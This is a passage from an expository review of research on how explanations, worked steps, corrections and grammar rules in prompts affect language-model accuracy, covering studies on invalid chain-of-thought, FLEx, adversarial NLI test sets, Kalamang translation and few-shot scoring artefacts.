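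Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts with valid steps had the best average accuracy. Prompts with invalid steps came close and beat prompts with answers only. The paper gives these averages only in a chart, so there is no exact figure for how much of the gain remained with invalid steps. Results varied a great deal between tasks, and no prompt was best on all of them.

Their invalid steps still had some valid content. The one for Boolean expressions correctly states that brackets come first and that "not" takes priority over "and" and "or", then claims that English does not permit multiple negatives. A model could ignore the nonsense and still use the reminder, which is operational detail. The researchers also tested only one model, which they chose because worked steps had helped it most in earlier data. On the other hand, they wrote each invalid example once and did not tune it,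 so the test probably understates what invalid steps can do.

While preparing the invalid prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found errors in at least three of the published "valid" ones. In one arithmetic example, −41 turns into −61 halfway through, but the product still comes out as 123. The original researchers confirmed the mistakes. So some of the gains that earlier work credited to sound reasoning came from prompts with faulty reasoning.

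*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found the same pattern with GPT-4 on shift ciphers, where decoding means moving each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. GPT-4's accuracy stayed about the same when the worked example contained many errors.

### What changes with forty false examples

These experiments used only a few examples, and their results may not hold for longer prompts. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of false examples from four or five to 40. It tested open models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters on GSM8K, on questions about dates, and on Coin Flip, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone. One set of prompts kept the worked steps but made the final answers wrong. Another kept the right answers but corrupted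 the steps, for example by swapping plus with minus and times with divide.

With four or five examples, false answers or false steps made little difference. With 40, either one cut accuracy by about half on GSM8K and the date questions. False answers lowered accuracy most on Coin Flip, because it has only two possible answers and the model learned to give the opposite one. False steps with correct answers hardly affected Coin Flip accuracy.

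One process could produce both results. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the prompt calls for faulty arithmetic, and that each faulty example is 1.2 times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. Five examples multiply the odds by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, which raises the probability only to about 2%. Forty examples multiply them by 1.2⁴⁰, or about 1,470, which raises it to about 94%. A test with five examples would suggest that the model ignores their content, when the evidence had just not yet outweighed the prior. Yang and colleagues similarly describe their results as a shift from what the model learned in training to what is in the prompt.

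They also gave models worked examples from a different task, such as judging claims about sport, before asking GSM8K questions. The models still reasoned about the arithmetic in the questions, and some of these prompts worked almost as well as prompts with examples from the same task. This seems to conflict with text-davinci-002's score of 11.0% when the steps in its examples were irrelevant. The results probably differ because each sports example answers its own question, while the irrelevant steps discuss Patricia's hair after a question about chocolates. The mismatched examples may teach the model that the steps need not match the question.

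Models can do all of these tasks to some extent without the examples, so the results are weak evidence about prompts that explain something the model could not know, such as which of two rules a writer meant. When Si and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 examples that fitted two readings equally well, the content of the explanations mattered a great deal.

### Explanations that carry the label in their wording

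An illogical explanation can also help if it contains a phrase that tends to accompany one answer. *FLamE* (Zhou, Zhang and Tan, 2023) studied this on e-SNLI, the sentence pairs that Ye and Durrett also used. For each test item, GPT-3 wrote one explanation for every possible answer (true, false and neither). RoBERTa, a much smaller model, then read the item with each explanation and chose an answer. Both models had trained on only 16 examples per answer. The combined system answered 84.3% of items correctly, against 78.6% for the best system without explanations.

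Zhou and colleagues read a sample of the explanations and judged that only 45% of those written for the correct answer supported it logically. But 95% used the kind of phrase typical of that answer. Explanations for "neither", for example, tend to contain the words "not know", whatever the sentences are about.

To test whether the small model relied on such phrases, they replaced nouns and verbs in the explanations at random, so that "The man is smiling, not frowning" became "The sailor is creating, not working". Only 4.5% of its predictions changed. Swapping in an explanation written for a different item with the same answer changed 7.5%.

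Zhou and colleagues conclude that the phrases are essential. That is plausible, but their test kept the phrases and damaged everything else. Predictions would also have stayed the same if the small model had made little use of the explanations, and its final answer came partly from a version of the model that was not given them. Deleting "not know" and keeping the rest would have been a more direct test.

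The gain also did not extend to e-HANS, a dataset built from sentence templates. The system scored 71.9% on it, while text-davinci-002 scored 85.7% with 16 examples per answer in its prompt and no explanations. The model in FLamE was also trained to use explanations, and a model that only reads them in a prompt may be better or worse at picking up such cues.

### Wrong answers with and without corrections

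Damaged explanations can serve as negative examples as well as controls. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) tested whether invalid steps improve a prompt when each example shows them beside valid ones. It produced the invalid steps mechanically, by shuffling the numbers and equations in a correct solution. A teacher would instead take a real mistake and explain what is wrong with it. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a corrective explanation adds anything beyond showing the mistake.

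One of their problems asks for the calories in a box that holds 4 bags of 20 cookies at 20 calories each. The wrong answer finds 400 calories in a bag and divides by 4. The right answer counts 80 cookies and multiplies by 20 to get 1,600. The correction between them points out that the total needs a multiplication by the number of bags, not a division. Each prompt had eight examples in one of three formats:

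- the question and the right answer;
- the question, the wrong answer, the correction and the right answer;
- the question, the wrong answer and the right answer.

The right answers were worked solutions in every format, so removing the correction still left the worked steps, which are also explanations. The study therefore cannot show that models do as well without explanations.

Older Llama models supplied the wrong answers, and GPT-4 wrote the corrections. The problems came from four datasets of increasing difficulty, from GSM8K and ASDiv to AQuA, which draws on graduate admissions tests, and PRM800K, which uses competition mathematics. The seven models had to solve new problems, correct wrong answers, and label answers as right or wrong. On PRM800K they also labelled individual steps in an answer. Four of the models come from Cohere, where most of the researchers work.

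The table gives the percentage of new GSM8K problems that each model solved.

| Model | Right answer only | Wrong answer, correction, right answer | Wrong and right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 91.8 | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| Command R | 63.1 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Command R+ | 69.7 | 76.0 | 79.9 |
| Command R Refresh | 78.9 | 75.9 | 79.2 |
| Command R+ Refresh | 75.6 | 82.0 | 86.3 |
| Titan Text G1 Express | 29.7 | 33.2 | 34.7 |
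| WizardLM | 91.3 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| Average | 71.4 | 72.6 | 75.1 |

Removing the correction helped six of the seven models and made no difference to WizardLM. Adding the wrong answers had less consistent effects. It raised both versions of Command R+ by more than 10 points but lowered Command R by 2.6, and Command R lost 6.4 points when the prompt included both the wrong answers and the corrections. Llama 3 70B's scores varied by 1.5 points across the conditions, which is about one and a half standard errors if the test used all 1,319 GSM8K questions, without allowing for the pairing.

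Across all models, datasets and tasks, prompts with wrong answers and no corrections beat prompts with corrections in 88% of comparisons and beat prompts with right answers alone in 85%. These percentages count a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 30. Leaving out the correction raised scores by an average of 1.9 points for solving, 2.2 for editing and 6.2 for labelling whole answers, which is scored by F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. On solving, prompts with wrong answers and corrections did about as well on average as prompts with right answers alone.

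The exceptions go both ways:

- When Command R Refresh labelled ASDiv answers, it scored 54.8 with right answers only, 37.9 with corrections and 70.4 with the corrections removed.
- When the same model labelled single steps in PRM800K, the corrections gave the best score, 55.9, compared with 53.7 without them and 39.3 with right answers only.
- Llama 3 70B labelled AQuA answers best without seeing any mistakes. It scored 66.6 with right answers only and about 56 with either of the other formats.

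Adding wrong answers also makes the prompt longer, so Alazraki and colleagues tested a prompt with 14 right answers, which is about as long as eight pairs of wrong and right ones. The pairs still did better in more than 80% of comparisons, although Command R solved more GSM8K problems with the 14 right answers (64.3% against 60.5%). Length is therefore unlikely to explain the benefit of wrong answers. It is still unclear why the corrections did harm. The format that includes them is the longest of all, and no prompt had scrambled corrections of the same length, so the loss could come from the extra text, from errors in what GPT-4 wrote, or from the content of the corrections.

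Hase and Bansal's condition would predict no gain here, because a reader who sees 400 ÷ 4 beside 80 × 20 can work out what went wrong without the correction. But redundancy alone would leave accuracy unchanged. The researchers suggest that corrections add unnecessary constraints. For example, the model might imitate the format and write a correction when it should solve a problem. The researchers foresaw this and allowed very long outputs, so that a model could write a correction first and still have room to answer.

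All the scores come from one set of eight examples per dataset. The researchers averaged five runs, but the runs used the same prompts and differ only because of small variations in the models' online services. Ye and Durrett's results showed how much accuracy can vary with the choice of examples, and these five runs don't measure that variation.

Alazraki and colleagues also checked whether a model can explain mistakes without having seen corrections. Four expert annotators rated 300 explanations that models had written while labelling GSM8K answers, 100 for each prompt format, as 0 (poor), 1 (fair) or 2 (good). The average rating was 0.68 when the prompt showed only right answers, 0.98 when it showed wrong and right answers, and 1.01 when it also included corrections. The paper describes the explanations written without corrections as high-quality, but 0.98 is only "fair" on its own scale.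 If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.8, the difference of 0.03 has a standard error of about 0.11, so a benefit of 0.2 from corrections could have gone undetected. The difference of about 0.3 between showing mistakes and not showing them is more convincing.

### Corrections that someone has tested

In that study, no step tested whether a correction actually helped a model. Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *FLEx*, made this test the centre of their method, which works in several steps:

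1. The model answers training questions, and an algorithm sorts its errors into clusters using the model's own internal representation of each one.
2. A person takes the most typical error in each cluster and writes an explanation of what went wrong.
3. The model reads the question, its wrong answer and the explanation, and tries again. The person rewrites the explanation until the model gets the answer right, or gives up after several attempts and moves to the next error in the cluster.
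4. GPT-4o mini turns the surviving explanations, between 4 and 11 of them, into 50 candidate summaries.
5. The method picks one summary and places it in front of every test question. It averages 162 tokens (word pieces).

To choose the summary, Avsian and colleagues measure how much each explanation shifts the model's internal state on the error it was written for, and how much a candidate summary *s* shifts it on the same error. They prefer the summary that moves the model in the same direction:

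*J*(*s*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · cos(Δᵢ(explanation), Δᵢ(*s*))

Here Δᵢ is the shift on error *i*, the cosine measures whether two shifts point the same way, and the weight *w*ᵢ is the share of all errors in that error's cluster. Common kinds of mistake therefore count for more. The choice does not use the test questions, so it cannot inflate the test scores.

They tested 11 Gemma and Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on CounterBench, ReasonIF and GSM8K. CounterBench has questions about what would have happened in an invented causal chain if one event had not happened. ReasonIF tests whether a model obeys a formatting instruction, such as writing in capital letters, while it reasons. Compared with prompting for step-by-step reasoning without examples, the summary raised average accuracy by 8.7 points on CounterBench, 1.5 on GSM8K and 11.8 on ReasonIF.

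Avsian and colleagues report in their abstract a reduction of up to 83% in remaining errors, which is the best of 33 results. It comes from ReasonIF, a task about following a format, where the error rate of Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model fell from 21.7% to 3.7%. The average reduction was 34% on ReasonIF, 25% on CounterBench and 16% on GSM8K. In their example of a format mistake, a model wrote its reasoning in capitals but left the variable in "d > 0" in lower case, and the explanation was that the rule also covers mathematical notation. A model that can already write in capitals may need only that one line.

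On GSM8K, two methods with no corrections did better. Asking the model five times and taking the most common answer added 3.6 points, and including one similar problem with a correct worked solution in the prompt added 3.2 points.

### Whether the selection explains the disagreement

Alazraki and colleagues found that corrections add nothing or do harm, while Avsian and colleagues found large gains. The obvious difference is that Avsian and colleagues kept only corrections that worked. Their comparisons, which vary the text used to build the prefix, allow a partial check of whether this explains the different results. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points, relative to the plain step-by-step prompt.

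| Material in the prefix | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of tested explanations by people | +8.7 | +1.5 | +11.8 |
| The same explanations, not summarized | +2.2 | −6.0 | −2.3 |
| Summary of untested explanations by GPT-4o mini | −2.5 | −8.3 | −0.5 |
| Summary of correct solutions, with no explanations | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.3 |

In the first and third rows, people wrote the tested explanations and GPT-4o mini wrote the untested ones, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from testing. Avsian and colleagues interpret it as evidence that testing matters, but separating testing from the choice of writer would take untested explanations by the same people. The average also depends heavily on the smallest models. On GSM8K, the untested summaries lowered the accuracy of Qwen's 0.5-billion-parameter model from 24.8% to 0.9% and that of its 1.5-billion-parameter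 model from 50.3% to 11.8%. These two models account for about two thirds of the total loss.

The second row is closest to Alazraki and colleagues' prompts, because the model reads the corrections themselves. These explanations had all passed the test, but they lowered average accuracy on GSM8K by 6.0 points. The loss again comes from small models, here the three smallest Qwen models. The other eight models gained 0.8 points on average. So for larger models, tested corrections shown word for word had little effect on GSM8K accuracy, much like the untested corrections that GPT-4 wrote for Alazraki and colleagues.

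So selection is probably not the main reason for the disagreement. Two other differences seem to matter more. First, the two studies added corrections to different prompts. Alazraki and colleagues' prompts already contained eight worked solutions, so the corrections had to help beyond what those solutions did. The summary in FLEx only had to improve on a prompt with no examples.

The other is the form of the text that the model reads. The summaries consist of operational detail, general rules for doing the task such as "Treat 'A or B' as independently sufficient". These rules were drawn from the corrections but no longer mention any particular mistake. The last row of the table suggests that the explanations helped, since GPT-4o mini wrote much weaker summaries when it had the correct solutions instead. FLEx is therefore better evidence for writing rules based on observed errors than for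 showing a model its errors and explaining them. Neither study added such a summary to Alazraki and colleagues' eight pairs of wrong and right answers, which would be an informative test.

Avsian and colleagues also tested whether the rules help on a different set of questions. They gave the summaries built from CounterBench errors to Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model on CLadder, a separate set of about 10,000 causal reasoning questions. The summary of the model's own errors had added 8.1 points on CounterBench but only 1.5 on CLadder, which makes *G* about −6.7. Summaries built from the errors of the other ten models added between 0.1 and 2.4 points on CLadder. All eleven changes were positive, so something general did transfer, but most of the benefit was limited to the kind of question the explanations were written for.

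## Adversarial, shifted and new cases

Researchers often call a change of test material, such as FLEx's move from CounterBench to CLadder, a distribution shift and test a model's "robustness" to it, but the term covers at least three different changes. The invented refund rule (no refund over $200 without a manager's approval) can illustrate them:

- A misleading input contains something that points to the wrong answer. A customer wants $340 back for a bicycle and writes that this is "only a small refund, well under the limit".
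- A new domain changes the subject matter but keeps the rule. The shop starts to sell concert tickets, and a customer wants $340 back for a pair.
- A case that the rule's author did not foresee is one where the wording leaves the answer open, such as the $250 store credit.

The rule settles the bicycle and the tickets, so the model only has to apply it. To settle the store credit, the model has to work out what the rule's author would have wanted. The experiments below test misleading inputs, new domains and rules that are new to the model. None tests a case the rule's author did not foresee, because a definition or a grammar rule fixes the correct answer to every test item.

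### How a shortcut works

Most tests with misleading inputs use language inference, in which a model judges whether a premise entails a claim, contradicts it, or does neither. This is the task in e-SNLI, which adds explanations to the SNLI dataset. In SNLI, claims that contain "not" are mostly contradictions, probably because adding "not" is an easy way to write one.

Suppose 100 claims in a test contain "not" and 80 of them are contradictions. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever a claim contains the word gets 80 of the 100 right without using the premise. If someone rebuilds the test so that "not" is equally common under all three answers, the same model gets about 33 of every 100 such claims right.

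One item from NaN, a test set about negation, has the premise "Not all people have had the opportunities you have had" and the claim "Some people have not had the opportunities you have had". The claim follows from the premise, but a model that relies on the word "not" would call it a contradiction.

Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI*, measured how well a model can score using such shortcuts. They removed the premise from e-SNLI items, which makes the task impossible to do properly. T0, an 11-billion-parameter model they had trained on the answers alone, still got 63.7% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

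### Five models on eight misleading test sets

He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, tested whether answer explanations in a prompt protect a model against misleading inputs. Each prompt had eight solved examples. For most of the inference tests these came from e-SNLI, and for the paraphrase tests, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same, they came from QQP, a collection of question pairs from the website Quora. He and colleagues repeated each experiment four times with different examples and compared four kinds of prompt:

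- examples without explanations;
- examples with explanations that people had written;
- examples with explanations that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) had written after reading one human-written sample for each possible answer;
- examples with explanations that ChatGPT had written without any samples.

The five models were Mistral and Zephyr (7 billion parameters each), Vicuna (30 billion), Llama 2 (70 billion) and GPT-3.5 Turbo itself. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model gained from ChatGPT's explanations based on human samples, compared with no explanations. SNLI and QQP are the ordinary test sets.

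| Test set | What it contains | Mistral | Zephyr | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | ordinary pairs from image captions | +2.0 | +7.1 | −0.2 | +4.9 | +3.6 |
| HANS | premises and claims that share many words | +4.2 | +6.4 | +5.1 | +7.6 | +3.6 |
| ISCS | pairs that mislead a model using only word choice | +5.3 | +3.6 | +2.8 | −5.4 | +10.5 |
| NaN | negation of part of a sentence | +7.4 | +2.0 | +4.9 | +4.4 | +3.1 |
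| ST | added negations, typos and nonsense phrases | +10.8 | +8.8 | +6.1 | +4.3 | +11.2 |
| PICD | SNLI pairs that a classifier got wrong from the claim alone | +1.0 | +5.2 | −5.5 | +3.0 | +12.9 |
| PISP | surface patterns that usually go with another answer | +24.6 | +17.2 | +15.0 | +7.3 | +24.3 |
| ANLI | items that people wrote to fool earlier models | +7.1 | +5.0 | +7.5 | +5.0 | +3.5 |
| QQP | ordinary question pairs | +0.4 | +0.4 | −3.2 | −3.2 | −2.5 |
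| PAWS | question pairs with similar words but different meanings | +4.2 | +3.8 | +0.3 | +2.0 | +11.1 |

Explanations raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points across the eight misleading sets and lowered it in only two of the 40 results. On ordinary items, they raised SNLI accuracy by 3.5 points on average and lowered QQP accuracy by 1.6. The average gain on the seven misleading language inference sets was 6.9 points, so *G* (the gain on shifted items minus the gain on ordinary ones) is about 3.4 for that task. *G* is above 5 for Mistral, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo and slightly negative for Zephyr and Llama 2.

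Much of this comes from PISP, where Mistral started at 23.0%, below the rate for guessing. Without PISP, the average gain on misleading inference items falls to 5.0 points and *G* to about 1.6. GPT-3.5 Turbo's large gain on PAWS also started from a low base, with accuracy rising from 42.9% to 54.0% on a task where guessing would give 50%.

He and colleagues marked differences as significant at a *p*-value below 0.1, a lenient threshold, and some scores varied a lot between the four runs. For example, Vicuna's 61.6% on PICD has a spread of 8.9 points, so its loss there could be due to chance. The overall direction of the results is more convincing than any single score.

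### Human-written explanations did worse

The next table gives each model's average accuracy over all the test sets, including the two ordinary ones and counting the three rounds of ANLI separately.

| Explanations in the prompt | Mistral | Zephyr | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 59.8 | 61.4 | 60.3 | 62.4 |
| Human-written | 53.5 | 59.3 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 66.2 |
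| ChatGPT, without samples | 46.4 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 48.1 | 66.0 |
| ChatGPT, with human samples | 57.1 | 65.5 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 69.7 |

Human-written explanations helped two models and hurt three. They raised accuracy on ordinary SNLI items for all five, by 0.2 to 6.1 points, but the gain often disappeared on misleading items. For Llama 2, SNLI accuracy rose by 3.7 points while average accuracy on the seven misleading inference sets fell by 1.8, so *G* is about −5.5. *G* is negative for every model except Mistral, so SNLI results alone would overstate the benefit of explanations for the other four.

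He and colleagues examined the models' output to find out why. With human-written explanations in the prompt, the models tended to copy the premise and the claim into a fixed pattern. Given the premise "None of them supported her" and the claim "One of them supported her", Zephyr wrote, "If none of them supported her, then one of them did not support her." With ChatGPT's explanations, Zephyr wrote that the claim contradicts the premise, "which states that none of them supported her". This explanation identifies how the sentences are related instead of only restating them, as the human-style one does.

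This account fits the e-SNLI samples given to ChatGPT, such as "The boy peers out of a window, so the boy looks out the window", but it rests mainly on a measure of word overlap. Some of the better-performing explanations are also not very insightful. For the NaN item about opportunities, Zephyr's explanation was that the claim is a direct result of the premise "and the label assigned is entailment", which gives an answer but no reason for it.

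According to He and colleagues, the explanations ChatGPT wrote without human samples were too long, and models imitating them contradicted themselves. When they asked ChatGPT for shorter explanations, averaging 27 tokens, Mistral's average score rose from 46.4% to 56.2% and Zephyr's from 58.1% to 62.3%. Mistral's new score is within a point of its score with the sample-based explanations, so for that model the human samples may have helped mainly by showing ChatGPT how much to write.

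The length of the explanations matters here in a way that human judges missed. Four of the researchers rated a mixture of explanations, and three preferred ChatGPT's to the human-written ones. Yet the explanations ChatGPT wrote without samples lowered the average accuracy of four of the five models.

### Mismatched explanations and better examples

He and colleagues also ran two controls on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one, they shuffled ChatGPT's explanations so that each stood beside the wrong example, and in the other, they attached human-written explanations from unrelated items. Both prompts scored well below the one with no explanations. This rules out prompt length as the cause of the gains, and it matches the drop that irrelevant worked steps caused in text-davinci-002. Neither control used on-topic but illogical explanations, which kept most of the gain in arithmetic.

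A different way to improve a prompt is to choose better examples. He and colleagues tried three methods that search the whole training set for examples similar to each test item. They compared them with explanations on SNLI and on the average of the misleading inference sets:

| Prompt | Zephyr, SNLI | Zephyr, misleading | GPT-3.5 Turbo, SNLI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 67.1 | 57.2 | 71.9 | 61.4 |
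| Random examples with ChatGPT's explanations | 74.2 | 63.7 | 75.5 | 69.8 |
| Best selection method | 79.9 | 59.7 | 77.4 | 59.5 |

Selected examples worked better than explanations on ordinary items but worse on misleading ones, probably because the search picks examples with similar wording, which is what makes those items misleading. He and colleagues did not add explanations to the selected examples to test whether the two gains combine, because they considered it too expensive to write explanations for the full training set.

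### Examples from another domain

In a smaller experiment, He and colleagues came closer to testing a new domain under the same rule. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on the first two rounds of ANLI, with examples from either ANLI's own training set or e-SNLI. The two datasets share a definition of "follows from" but contain different material.

| Test set | Source of the examples | No explanations | ChatGPT's explanations | Gain |
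|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | ANLI | 62.4 | 68.5 | +6.1 |
| ANLI, round 1 | e-SNLI | 52.6 | 65.0 | +12.4 |
| ANLI, round 2 | ANLI | 51.7 | 54.4 | +2.7 |
| ANLI, round 2 | e-SNLI | 43.9 | 53.2 | +9.3 |

The explanations helped more when the examples came from the other dataset, with a *G* of 6.3 points on round 1 and 6.6 on round 2. This is better evidence than a comparison of SNLI with HANS because only the examples change, so the difficulty of the test items cannot explain the difference.

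This evidence comes from a single model, and ANLI is deliberately tricky as well as different from e-SNLI in subject matter. The ANLI examples may therefore have taught the model to expect tricks, and the explanations may have partly replaced that information. On NaN and PICD, the source of the examples changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, with or without explanations, so there was no gap for the explanations to close.

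### Training a model to explain its answers

The word "prompting" in the title of Kavumba and colleagues' paper is misleading, because they fine-tuned their models. They trained T0 and the smaller T5-3B on a third of the e-SNLI and ANLI training data, with and without explanations in the target output. The prompt contained only the question, and a target with an explanation reads, for example, "No it is neutral because the person is not necessarily training his horse."

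The answer also comes before the explanation, as in answer-then-explain prompts, so any gain must come from how training changed the weights. In Hase and Bansal's terms, the explanation is a target here, whereas in He and colleagues' experiment it is an input.

T5-3B gained 3.4 points on ordinary e-SNLI items and 6.9, 13.6 and 16.9 points on the three rounds of ANLI. The models had trained on other ANLI items, so this tests misleading inputs within a familiar domain. Counter-NLI, a set of SNLI items that people edited to change the answer, was not in the training data. T5-3B gained 9.0 points on it and T0 only 1.1.

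On the HANS items where the claim is a complete phrase taken from the premise, explanations lowered T5-3B's accuracy from 38.6% to 17.1% but raised T0's from 24.3% to 53.9%. Kavumba and colleagues left explaining the discrepancy to future work.

They argue that the explanations prevented shortcuts, because T0 scored only 33.1% without the premise after training on explanations. Guessing would give about that score, but so would giving the same answer to every input without a premise, so the result does not show how the model treats "not" when the premise is there. Their test of the explanations' content has a similar problem. When they trained T0 to write random words in place of explanations, its accuracy was zero. Guessing would get about a third right, so the training had probably stopped T0 from giving usable answers.

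### A language from one grammar book

The model already knows how to do language inference, so explanations can only direct its attention. A grammar book, however, can contain rules that were absent from the model's training data. Earlier researchers had reported that a model could translate Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no written texts, after reading one 500-page grammar.

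A grammar book contains both explanations of the grammar and example sentences with translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the two and gave each to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that can read very long prompts. They scored translations of 100 test sentences with chrF++, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference in its short strings of characters and words.

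| Text in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's translated examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Translated sentences that share words with the test sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

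Most of the gain came from the translated examples. Adding the explanations to them lowered the score by 0.3 points for translation into English and raised it by 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues report the second figure as 0.7 because they compare the whole book with a tidier version of the examples that includes word-by-word glosses. For translation into Kalamang, 800 tokens of well-chosen sentences scored higher than the whole book's 99,600 tokens.

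Grammar explanations alone doubled the score for translation into Kalamang, from 11.0 to 22.6. Aycock and colleagues attribute the gain to the Kalamang words in the explanations. Across their prompts, the share of test-set words that appeared in the prompt predicted the score well, whether or not the prompt contained grammar. A plain word list scored higher than the explanations for translation both into and out of Kalamang.

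The pattern was similar in Nepali and Guarani, which have more written text. The book's explanations made Gemini worse at translating into Guarani. It scored 26.6 with no help, 25.8 with the book's examples and 19.3 with the explanations. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Manchu, found that grammar excerpts helped only slightly.

chrF++ may hide part of what grammar contributes, because it gives more weight to vocabulary than to correct inflection. A wrong verb ending changes a few characters, while a missing noun changes a whole word. Aycock and colleagues therefore also tested two tasks that depend on grammar more directly: choosing between a real Kalamang sentence and a scrambled one, and labelling the grammatical parts of words. Adding a list of standard grammatical features, such as word order, to the translated examples raised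 accuracy by up to 3 points on the first task and from 45.4% to 46.1% on the second, a difference of a few labels in a test of 447 words. With only the book's explanations, accuracy on the second task was 21.0%.

### Invented languages that isolate the rule

Removing the examples from a grammar book could confuse a model, because the remaining explanations refer to sentences that are no longer there. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, avoided this by writing short grammars for invented languages. They made the languages by enciphering French or Latin, which turns "les coraux" ("the corals") into a string no model has seen but keeps the pattern that forms the plural. Every prompt had dictionary entries, to which some added the relevant grammar excerpt and others added only its translated examples.

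The model has to apply the plural rule to dictionary words, most of which never appear in the grammar book. This resembles a new domain, but unlike in the store credit example, the rule plainly covers the new word and only one form is correct.

Marmonier and colleagues found that models learn measurably from the explanations, but less as the grammar becomes more complex. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on worked steps that applied French-based rules. This improved its translations, but the improvement did not carry over well to more complex rules or to the Latin-based languages, whose type of grammar did not appear in the training.

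Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, went further and replaced natural languages with a pair of invented ones. Their prompts gave a formal grammar with a rule for every word and phrase, but no translated examples. The grammar is like a policy made up only of operational detail, since it covers every case and gives no reasons. A translation counted as correct only if every word was right.

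GPT-5 was nearly perfect on the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, so models can follow explicit rules without examples. Its accuracy dropped sharply as grammars grew from a few hundred words toward the several thousand that a human language needs. It also fell once sentences passed 20 words.

The model's prior training interfered with its handling of script but hardly with its handling of word order. Putting the object first and the subject last, an order that fewer than 1% of languages use, made almost no difference. Writing the target language in Hebrew letters with vowel marks reduced accuracy to zero, even though the rules contained every word the model needed. Petty and colleagues suggest that models are biased toward sequences of characters like those in their training data. They say their results temper Aycock and colleagues' conclusion, but their prompts contained no translated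 examples, so the results cannot show whether rules help when the prompt already includes examples.

### One relevant rule or a whole textbook

*Explain-then-Process* (Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested explicit rules in languages that models know well. Each test item is a pair of sentences, only one of which is grammatical. In the pair "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" and "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes", the first is correct because "ever" has to fall within the scope of "only".

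When choosing between two sentences, Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased both, which hid the difference between them, and chose the second. A strong model then wrote a beginner's explanation of the relevant rule, without full example sentences. Adding this explanation to the prompt raised average accuracy across English, Chinese and Russian from 75.0% to 84.8% for three smaller models and from 88.0% to 95.2% for GPT-4o and Sonnet.

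Scheinberg and colleagues kept only the grammatical topics on which GPT-4o had done worst in an initial test, so its starting score is probably somewhat too low and its gain too high. Comparisons with their controls do not have this problem, because all the prompts used the same topics. On the English items, GPT-4o scored 75.8% with an explanation of an irrelevant rule and 90.2% with the relevant one. GPT-3.5 scored 64.1% and 72.5%.

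When the prompt contained the explanations of all the English rules at once, GPT-4o scored 77.8% and GPT-3.5 scored 61.3%, about the same as with an irrelevant rule. This may partly explain why the Kalamang grammar helped so little. The model had to find the relevant paragraph in 81,300 tokens of explanation as well as apply it.

The wording of a rule also mattered. On English items about verbs and their objects, GPT-3.5 scored 79.3% with Sonnet's explanation and 46.7% with one that OpenAI's o1 wrote for the same rule. Replacing the rule with three solved pairs raised the large models' scores in English by about 7 points, but lowered the small models' scores in all three languages, by 12 to 13 points on average. Apparently the large models could infer the rule from three pairs and so gained less from an explanation.

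## Newer and reasoning models: where the gains shrink or reverse

An explained grammar rule helped large models less than small ones. Explanations may also help less in arithmetic and logic now than they did for text-davinci-002, which gained as much as 15 points from explained examples. Newer models have seen many worked solutions in training, and most now write out intermediate steps without any examples. Reasoning models write even more, often thousands of words before they answer, because of training that usually rewards correct final answers.

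In this literature, "chain of thought" can mean either the reasoning a model writes about the question it has to answer or the worked steps in the solved examples, which someone else wrote about other questions. A model can benefit from one and not the other, so a study has to hold one constant while it varies the other. The experiments below date from 2025 and 2026, but their models are smaller or older than the leading systems of late 2026. The newest are open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with at most 31 billion parameters.

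### A scoring rule that favoured examples

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K's 1,319 word problems and MATH's 5,000 high school competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, so the models wrote their own reasoning in every condition, and only the worked examples varied.

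Cheng and colleagues traced the apparent gain from eight worked examples on GSM8K to the scoring. Widely used evaluation programs treat the last number in a model's output as its answer. If a model without examples gives a boxed answer of 18 and then adds that this is the total for 2 weeks, the program records 2 and marks the answer wrong. Examples that end with "So the answer is 18" teach the model to end with its answer. When they changed the program to read the boxed number, the zero-shot scores rose above all the few-shot scores.

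They also tested examples with parts blanked out, using the old scoring. Examples containing only "xxx" and the closing phrase "So the answer is" still beat the zero-shot prompt. When "xxx" replaced the closing phrase as well, the gain disappeared, so it had come from the answer format alone.

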